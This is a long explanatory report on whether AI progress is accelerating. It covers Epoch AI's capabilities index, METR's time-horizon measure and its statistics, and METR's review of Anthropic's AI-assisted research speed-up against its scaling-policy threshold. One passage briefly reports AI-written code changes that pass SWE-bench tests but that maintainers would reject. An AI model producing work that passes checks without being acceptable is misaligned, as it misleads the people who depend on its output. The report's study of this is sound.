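The best available model is on average three points behind the technology when releases are six months apart, but only half a point behind when they are monthly. Switching to monthly releases therefore adds 2.5 points to the gain in the third half-year, which would look like an acceleration at that moment. Daily interpolation draws a straight line from each record to the next, which removes the lag and recovers the steady gain of six points.

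The April study prepared its data in four ways to check whether such choices affected the result:

- Records at release: only models that beat all earlier ones.
- Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- Daily maximum: the best score available on each day.
- Daily interpolation: a straight line between successive records.

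For the two sets based on releases, the researchers calculated the prediction errors per day as well as per release, because using only per-release errors would give more weight to periods with many releases. The main conclusions were the same in all cases.

Using record scores introduces another bias, which interpolation doesn't correct. If several equally capable models have scores with random errors, the highest score is probably too high. With a standard error of one point, the higher of two such scores is on average 0.6 points too high, and the highest of ten is 1.5 points too high. A growing number of strong models can therefore raise the frontier slightly even if no model is better. This affects the set of named releases less, because those models weren't selected by score.

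### Acceleration on three of the four measures

The three measures that showed a speed-up were the capabilities index, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted these measures best. In those trends, reasoning models started at a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

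But several other accelerating curves predicted about as well on each measure. To decide which curves were close to the best, the researchers repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation or a tenth of the days each time. They kept every curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. Too many curves passed this rough, informal check for the study to settle on a growth rate.

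The three positive results are also not independent. The mathematics index uses MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME competition, and all of these contribute to the capabilities index. Many of the same models appear in the data for all three results.

Epoch AI also cautions that these measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have deliberately worked on them. Progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. High index values don't guarantee good performance on such tasks either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest index values, on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

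The fourth measure was an index built from WeirdML V2, a newer version of the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A single straight line predicted the index best. The researchers adjusted the scores for guessing and for the highest attainable score on each question, so a ceiling effect is not an obvious explanation. Epoch AI suggests that the test conditions may matter, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change in speed.

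### A jump, a change of speed or a continuing acceleration

"Progress has accelerated" can describe at least three patterns, which lead to very different forecasts. The table gives invented yearly gains for each.

| Pattern | Gains in five successive years |
|---|---|
| Jump of 5 points in the third year | 6, 6, 11, 6, 6 |
| One-time change of speed | 6, 6, 14, 14, 14 |
| Continuing acceleration | 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 |

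A jump, a one-time change in speed and a continuing acceleration all produce a faster third year. After a jump, progress returns to its old speed. After a one-time change, it stays at the new speed, and in a continuing acceleration it keeps getting faster.

A one-time jump in scores when reasoning models arrived cannot explain the data by itself. In an update from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models without reasoning. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year, and the other rises 6. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. If reasoning models had then improved at that slower rate, the best of them would have reached about 148 by June 2026, but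 it reached 162.5.

It is less clear that there was a jump. If we extend the two lines backwards, they meet in early February 2024, so a single bend at about that time, without a jump, would lead to almost the same later scores. This helps explain why the December analysis, which required the two lines to connect, put the break several months before the first reasoning model.

Progress also sped up among models without reasoning. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and then by 11.1 points in the following year. The slope of 6 points a year averages a nearly flat year and a fast one. GPT-4's score may be too high, since a version from June 2023 scored four points lower. Even from that lower score, the early pace was only about 5 points a year. Reasoning models are therefore unlikely to explain the whole speed-up.

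A continuing acceleration, unlike a one-time change of speed, would make scores curve upward within the reasoning period. Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026. A quadratic curve fitted to their scores has an acceleration of 2.6 points per year per year, with a standard error of 2.5. The data are compatible with both a constant speed and a speed that rises by 7 points per year every year.

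Comparing the forecasts with new results won't quickly show which of these possibilities is right. By January 2027, the straight line reaches 170 and the quadratic curve 172, both within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval around the line, which runs from 166 to 176.

### Scores since June 2026

The latest scores show how much the apparent pace of progress can depend on when it is measured. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by the end of August. The trend line had reached 165 by then, so progress seemed to be slowing. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, which brought the frontier back to the line. On 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, six points above the line and at the edge of the 90% prediction interval. Bogaart and colleagues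 call that score notable but "just one data point".

The switch to a Bayesian index in the same month complicates the comparison. GPT-6 Astra now scores 169 instead of 166, because of the new method, additional test results or both. If Fable 5.2 gained the same three points, its score on the old index would be about 171, well inside the prediction interval.

Those three points also affect the test for continuing acceleration. Adding the two new models to the quadratic fit with scores of 166 and 171 gives an acceleration of 3.1 points per year, per year, with a standard error of 1.5. Using their new scores of 169 and 174 gives 6.3, with a standard error of 1.7. The larger estimate is less convincing than it looks because it mixes new scores for two models with old scores for the other thirteen. Both calculations also ignore the uncertainty in each model's score, which is typically about three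 points either way for the newest models. The autumn scores are some evidence that progress is still accelerating, but consistently calculated scores could easily weaken that evidence.

An exceptional model may also be a one-time jump, since an unusually large increase in training computation can bring progress forward without a lasting change of speed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered this possibility in spring 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Outside estimates placed Mythos close to the trend on Epoch AI's index, but it was above it on Anthropic's own version. Todd therefore proposed checking whether the next one or two major models were also above the trend. On Epoch AI's index, the next two records were only 1.6 and 0.5 points above the line. Fable 5.2 cannot be checked in the same way until later models are released.

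## METR's time horizon: ability measured in hours of human work

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures AI ability in human working time, a familiar unit, whereas a ten-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long o3 worked on them.

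### From pass rates to minutes

METR's tasks are mostly software work, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR assigned human times to the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set. Software engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, with the same instructions as the AI models, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

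METR then fits a logistic curve to each AI model's results:

ln(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes humans t minutes, α is the logit of p for a one-minute task, and β is how much the logit falls each time the human time doubles. The chance of success is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose a model attempts five tasks many times each, with these invented results.

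| Human time | Doublings from one minute | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 97% | 32 to 1 |
| 4 minutes | 2 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 256 minutes | 8 | 11% | 1 to 8 |

Each doubling of the human time halves the odds of success, so β is ln 2, or 0.69, and α is 3.47. The odds are even after five doublings, which puts the 50% horizon at 32 minutes, although none of the tasks takes 32 minutes. The 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is 8 minutes.

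The logistic curve is an assumption here too. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an alternative, in which the success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length, called the half-life. A model with a half-life of 32 minutes has the same 50% horizon as the model in the table and a similar 80% horizon, about 10 minutes. The two curves differ most on tasks far from the horizon. On 256-minute tasks, the model with the half-life would succeed only 0.4% of the time, instead of 11%.

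### What human times add to item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the difficulty of questions from test takers' answers, on a scale with no natural unit. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, which doesn't depend on the AI results. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's method as IRT with an external scale, and compare it to the Lexile scale for reading.

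Testers can also extend a trend by replacing easy tasks with harder ones, without needing questions shared between the old and new sets, because each new task has its own human time. But this works only if human time predicts difficulty for AI in the same way on both sets, and it doesn't always. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR itself found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and other researchers found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of paid work.

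Even when ability is measured in hours, whether progress counts as steady or accelerating depends on the axis. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line on the logarithmic axis of METR's chart but curves upward on a linear axis in hours. A manager who wants to know how much work to hand over at once might reasonably prefer the linear axis.

Equal steps on the logarithmic axis also aren't equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models without assuming that task difficulty rises in a straight line along that axis. The relationship was close to a straight line overall, but difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

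An exaggerated example shows how this could create a false acceleration. Suppose each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where it adds only a quarter of a unit. If ability grows by one unit every six months, the horizon goes from 1 minute to 2, 32, 64 and then 128 minutes. It grows sixteenfold in the six months between 2 and 32 minutes, even though ability grew at a constant rate.

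METR's straight-line conversion from time to difficulty smooths out such jumps. Nguyen and Fithian's own IRT model estimates abilities without a time unit, and when they rescaled those abilities, the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). So METR's chart is close to a chart of latent ability with hours marked on its axis, and a straight line on it means roughly steady growth in logits. The two statisticians do not dispute the exponential trend.

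### A shortening doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lists GPT-2, from February 2019, at two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 50 minutes. That is 10.6 doublings in six years, or one every 6.8 months, which is close to the seven-month estimate.

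The original paper noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 days historically. In January 2026, METR revised its task set, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days, though the points fit a straight line slightly less well. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so this trend uses the old estimates for those models. For models released since 2023, the new estimate of the doubling time was 131 days.

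METR updated the measure again on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

| Date of estimate | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| August 2025 | 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
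| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The time horizon was also one of the three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up. The evidence for a change around 2024 is fairly good, because the change appears with both the original tasks and the January 2026 set. The further drop to 3.6 months is less certain, because METR changed the tasks again before making that estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, had already considered whether the choice of tasks might explain part of the faster growth.

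Estimates over short periods also depend heavily on which models are compared. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week (40 hours). Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. That makes three doublings in ten months, or one every 3.3 months. If we start from the 14.5 hours first reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the doubling time is 4.8 months.

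Progress was still faster than at least one METR researcher expected. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of just under 20 hours at the end of 2026.

### When models fail too few tasks

Although the time horizon has no maximum, the tasks used to measure it are limited in length. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, and describes even the expanded January set as "nearly saturated".

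*General capability* describes the measured horizon as roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's tasks. The five-task example shows why this might be so, and when it stops holding. As the horizon quadruples from 2 minutes to 8, 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, the average score on the five tasks goes from 23% to 41, 59, 77, 90 and 97%. The first three quadruplings each add about 18 points, so the score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the horizon. The last two add only 13 and 7 points because the horizon has passed the longest task and the ceiling effect has returned.

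METR's estimates became very imprecise as leading models reached this range. Natural 20's *The scariest chart in AI* puts the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 at 98 hours, almost seven times the central estimate. METR has since corrected a modelling error, so current figures may differ from those first published. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or more.

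Suppose a model attempts five tasks once each, that each task takes a human 16 hours, and that each doubling of human time halves the model's odds of success, as before. The table shows how likely each of two results is for different true horizons.

| True horizon | Chance of success on each task | Chance of exactly four successes | Chance of five successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 33% | 4% | 0.4% |
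| 16 hours | 50% | 16% | 3% |
| 32 hours | 67% | 33% | 13% |
| 64 hours | 80% | 41% | 33% |
| 128 hours | 89% | 35% | 55% |
| 256 hours | 94% | 23% | 74% |

Four successes out of five are evidence against a horizon of 8 hours, but they are about as likely at 32 hours as at 128. A perfect score sets no upper limit on the horizon. Successes rule out short horizons, but only failures rule out long ones, so a model that fails very few tasks gets an interval with a well-constrained lower end and an uncertain upper end. Shorter tasks do little to narrow the upper end, since models with horizons of 64 and 128 hours both pass almost all of them.

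Running each task more often adds less information than it seems to. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures. The real share is 83%. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so METR needs more long tasks.

METR's original method makes the upper end even less stable because it estimates a separate slope for each AI model. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 75% of four-hour tasks. A line through the two logits reaches zero at 16 hours, which is the model's horizon. If the model instead succeeds on 80% of the four-hour tasks, the horizon is 43 hours, and at 85% it is over 700 hours. Giving all models the same slope prevents such large jumps. With the slope from the five-task example, and using only the four-hour tasks, the three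 horizons would be 12, 16 and 23 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope also predicts held-out results better on nearly all their criteria. But for models near the ceiling, the shared slope comes mostly from weaker models, and nobody can check whether it still applies.

The interval for Mythos Preview spans 2.7 doublings, which is almost eleven months of progress at four months per doubling. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate models that clearly differ in ability, so the trend is visible over several years but not over shorter periods. The problem is somewhat smaller than the intervals suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If METR happened to choose unusually easy tasks, most of the horizons would be too long, but the ratios between them would change less.

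Other tests based on time horizons have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. These high scores made the S-shaped curve a less appropriate fit.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR responded to saturation with its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Alongside the time horizon, the update presents a capability model called MCI and a set of robustness checks. The new task set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set.

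METR chose some of the open-ended tasks to find out whether AI could automate AI research, a question it also studied inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models graded the arguments worse than people did.

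The results on evaluation design still improved. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the evaluations was useful, unless an evaluation can meet the bar without being useful. Faisal also reports that no model met the bar on judgment-heavy work.

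Even if the improvement is real, grades like these rank results without measuring the gaps between them, so they can't show acceleration. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

### Disputes over tasks and human times

Critics often object to the kind of task METR selected. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that a program could score every task in the original set. As with Epoch AI's measures, the speed-up since 2024 could therefore be real but mostly limited to work that a program can check, which suits reinforcement learning. The November tasks partly address this criticism. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, called them a welcome change but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

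Critics also question the human times. In the original study, according to the review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if it took more than eight hours. Averaging only the successful times leaves out the people who struggled most, so the recorded times are probably too short for hard tasks. The time limit also means that times for the longest tasks have to be estimated rather than measured. *BRIDGE* (2026) objects that direct timing requires a separate human study for every benchmark, and proposes predicting human times from AI results. That would be cheaper, but it would lose some of the advantage of a scale that doesn't depend on AI performance.

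*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all human times are double what they should be, every horizon is also doubled, and the number of doublings between two models stays the same.

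An error that varies with task length can change the trend. For example, stronger engineers may have tended to get the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. If this shortened the recorded times so that every true tenfold increase in length looked like an eightfold one, the measured doubling time would be about 11% too long, but steady growth would still look steady. A false acceleration would appear only if the distortion changed somewhere along the scale. If expert estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, for instance, while the measured times for shorter tasks were correct, the frontier would appear to gain an extra doubling as it moved from the shorter tasks to the longest ones. That is about four months of progress at the recent pace. The November update is more exposed to this error than earlier versions because it relies on estimates for its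 longest tasks.

How well the horizon describes real work is also disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. For the best models on 1 September 2026, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is Naam's conversion from Epoch Capabilities Index values rather than a METR measurement, so it includes the errors of both measures.

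A constant gap between METR's tasks and real work would not affect the growth rate. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts. If so, AI's ability to do ordinary work has accelerated less than its ability to do METR's tasks.

Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete. Naam's essay addresses this objection. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope from the five-task example, this would make the 80% horizon four times shorter, which is only a small part of the 133-fold gap. Impossible tasks could also slow measured growth if they became a larger share of what employees assign.

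METR does not claim that passing an automatic test is the same as doing the job. Its *Progress Report* links to a March 2026 note on code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark, but that the projects' maintainers would not accept. METR also writes in the report that it is studying how benchmark success translates into real-world impact. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has likewise found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

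## Anthropic's models since October 2025: a measured speed-up and its competing explanations

Anthropic tracks the progress of its Claude models on AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In 2026, the index's slope became part of the evidence on whether Claude is speeding up the research that produces its successors. The index has risen much faster since October 2025 than before, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain and its cause is disputed.

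AECI differs from Epoch AI's index mainly in its data, which includes models that Anthropic has not released and depends on the company's own test results. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's independent tests.

The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so it doesn't change even if a point on AECI differs in size from a point on Epoch AI's index. An uneven scale could produce a ratio of 1.9 from steady progress only if a point gained recently represented about half as much ability as one gained earlier.

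### The twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for meeting this threshold. Capabilities must be improving, or expected to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the speed-up comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

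Whether a company has crossed this threshold can depend on the baseline. Suppose a company's index rose by an average of 12 points a year before AI contributed much, but by 16 points a year in its best sustained period. The threshold is twice the best sustained rate, or 32 points a year, whereas doubling the average would give 24.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which came before this version of the policy, relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that progress might accelerate greatly before AI could fully automate research. A slope ratio could reveal such an acceleration even while people still do much of the work.

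In the spring, Anthropic compared new models with a trend line fitted to eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, was only 1.0 point above it. Opus 4.7 didn't directly affect Anthropic's slope ratio, which uses only models that advance the frontier.

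In the August risk report, Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research came close to the threshold of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the risk report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

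METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right given how uncertain such estimates are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

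In September, Anthropic still reported that it was below the threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with those models, described their effect on internal research as "in line with current trends". Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

The published estimates nevertheless rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports estimates of at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card, about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model and about 1.9 in METR's November assessment. Mowshowitz attributes the last increase to the addition of recent internal models. These estimates share most of their data, so they are not three independent signs that progress keeps getting faster.

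### METR's assessment

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model), headcount and AI use.

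METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited the review while preparing to sell shares to the public. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

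METR estimated that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its analysis choices, the central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

The confidence interval is good evidence of some acceleration, but it doesn't show whether the ratio has reached two. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is more worrying because a ratio of 1.1 would be close to steady progress. Collecting more scores would not necessarily narrow this range, because it comes from disagreement about how to analyse them.

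Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view.

METR based its conclusions on more than the index, but it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

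Benchmark saturation makes the newest models' index values less certain, which also makes the slope ratio less certain. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend on METR's AECI chart as 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 then implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

If saturation made the newest models' index values 3 points too high, the last year's gain would be 26 points and the ratio about 1.7. If it made them 3 points too low, the ratio would be 2.1. The values would have to be about 14 points too high to remove the acceleration completely. Saturation could therefore easily affect whether the estimated ratio is above or below two, but it is much less likely to explain the whole speed-up.

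### Separate speed-ups at OpenAI and Anthropic

When METR included models from all developers, the slope ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two interpretations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

Another explanation is that OpenAI's models sped up earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, compares the companies' trends on Epoch AI's public index. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, which also steepened the industry-wide trend because OpenAI had most of the best models at the time. Anthropic's slope did not change noticeably that year but roughly doubled in late 2025.

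METR's baseline starts in March 2024, just before the industry-wide breakpoint that Epoch AI found in April 2024. A baseline that includes all developers therefore falls almost entirely within the faster period, which would make any further speed-up after October 2025 smaller by comparison.

A frontier trend can also hide a speed-up at a company that is behind. Suppose the leading company is at 150 and gains 15 points a year, while its rival is at 140 and has just sped up from 10 points a year to 20.

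| Year | Leading company | Rival | Best of the two | Gain at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 140 | 150 | |
| 1 | 165 | 160 | 165 | 15 |
| 2 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 15 |
| 3 | 195 | 200 | 200 | 20 |

The rival's doubling of speed has no effect on the frontier for two years, and then appears as an increase of only a third.

Epoch AI's figures support nostalgebraist's description of the industry as a whole. If the early pace of 8.3 points a year had doubled twice, it would have reached about 33, far above the 14 points a year of the record-setting reasoning models.

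Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's pace may have doubled because of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents weren't yet good enough. That case suggests that a company's pace can double without much help from AI.

The timing doesn't fit nostalgebraist's explanation perfectly, because Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a reasoning mode, in February 2025, about eight months before the trend in its models changed. For the explanation to work, the amount of this training must have mattered more than its first use. METR's account is compatible with such a cause, since METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

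More index data from other companies could help to test the two explanations, though companies may differ in how much they use AI. If coding agents now double the pace of research, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time, because its researchers use such agents too. If reasoning training explains both breaks, OpenAI has already had its speed-up.

### A jump with the Mythos models

Anthropic's index may also have risen because of a one-time jump with the Mythos models, a possibility Todd raised in the spring. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus, which would be consistent with an unusually large training run.

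Mowshowitz says that a jump without a change in speed is a valid reading of the public models alone, but that the internal models rule it out. Dprkay agrees that a jump is not enough, but finds that a jump plus a smaller increase in speed fits METR's data quite well. In that fit, the slope after Mythos is 1.63 times the earlier slope, or 1.69 times if the change starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research.

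We can calculate how much a jump can contribute to a slope ratio. Suppose progress runs at 15 points a year until October 2025, and we fit two lines that meet at that date. New models then arrive at regular intervals, and any jump comes six months after the lines meet. We set the jump at 6 points, about the distance between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's old trend.

| What happens after October 2025 | Fitted slope ratio after one year | Fitted slope ratio after two years |
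|---|---|---|
| Jump of 6 points, no change in speed | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| Jump of 6 points, then 1.63 times the old speed | 1.65 | 1.68 |
| Twice the old speed from October 2025 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A jump of this size and timing can raise the fitted ratio from 1 to 1.45, which is half of the increase needed to reach 1.9. A jump alone would have to be 12 points to produce the full increase. After another year, the jump will affect the fitted ratio less, so the ratio will fall if the underlying speed has not changed. More releases can therefore distinguish a pure jump from a lasting speed-up fairly well. Distinguishing a lasting speed-up from a jump with a smaller change in speed is harder, and METR's current interval includes both.

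Two of the internal models share dates with public models, and dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same trained models. They differ from the public versions by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If dprkay is right, each pair should count as closer to one observation than two.

The Opus models give conflicting evidence about a jump. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but was close to the old trend, as we would expect if Mythos led because of its size. But Opus 5.5 is close to the Mythos trend, and dprkay's line through the recent Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year. Dprkay suggests that Anthropic may now train Opus models on Mythos's outputs, which would let them catch up, but thinks this is only part of the explanation.

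METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Dprkay points out that this might rule out only a change in how quickly compute grows, not a single larger-than-usual training run. Knowing how much compute was used for each model would resolve the ambiguity, but more index values would not, because a larger training run and a better algorithm could produce the same jump.

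### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Its reasons are redacted, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. A slope ratio can't show how much of the acceleration comes from AI, because hiring, better training methods and AI assistance would all make the same line steeper.

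The percentage of the speed-up caused by AI matters because Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration attributable to AI. A ratio of 1.9 means that the pace has increased by 90%. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone raised the pace by 72%, to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic could then truthfully deny that AI had doubled the pace of progress, even if the overall pace had nearly doubled.

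But the policy, as Cotra describes it, requires that overall progress double and that AI be a plausible cause, not that AI account for the full doubling. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likewise objects that Anthropic did not declare its research-automation threshold crossed when it released those models on 9 November. Shortly before the release, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

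METR's account of the causes also raises the question of whether the pace kept rising after late 2025. Factors other than AI may have caused most of the speed-up in late 2025 but only a fifth of it a year later. If so, either the total pace stayed the same and their contribution shrank as AI's grew, or the pace increased during the year and a single straight line hides the change. Dprkay favours the second, with progress at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and about twice the old rate only recently.

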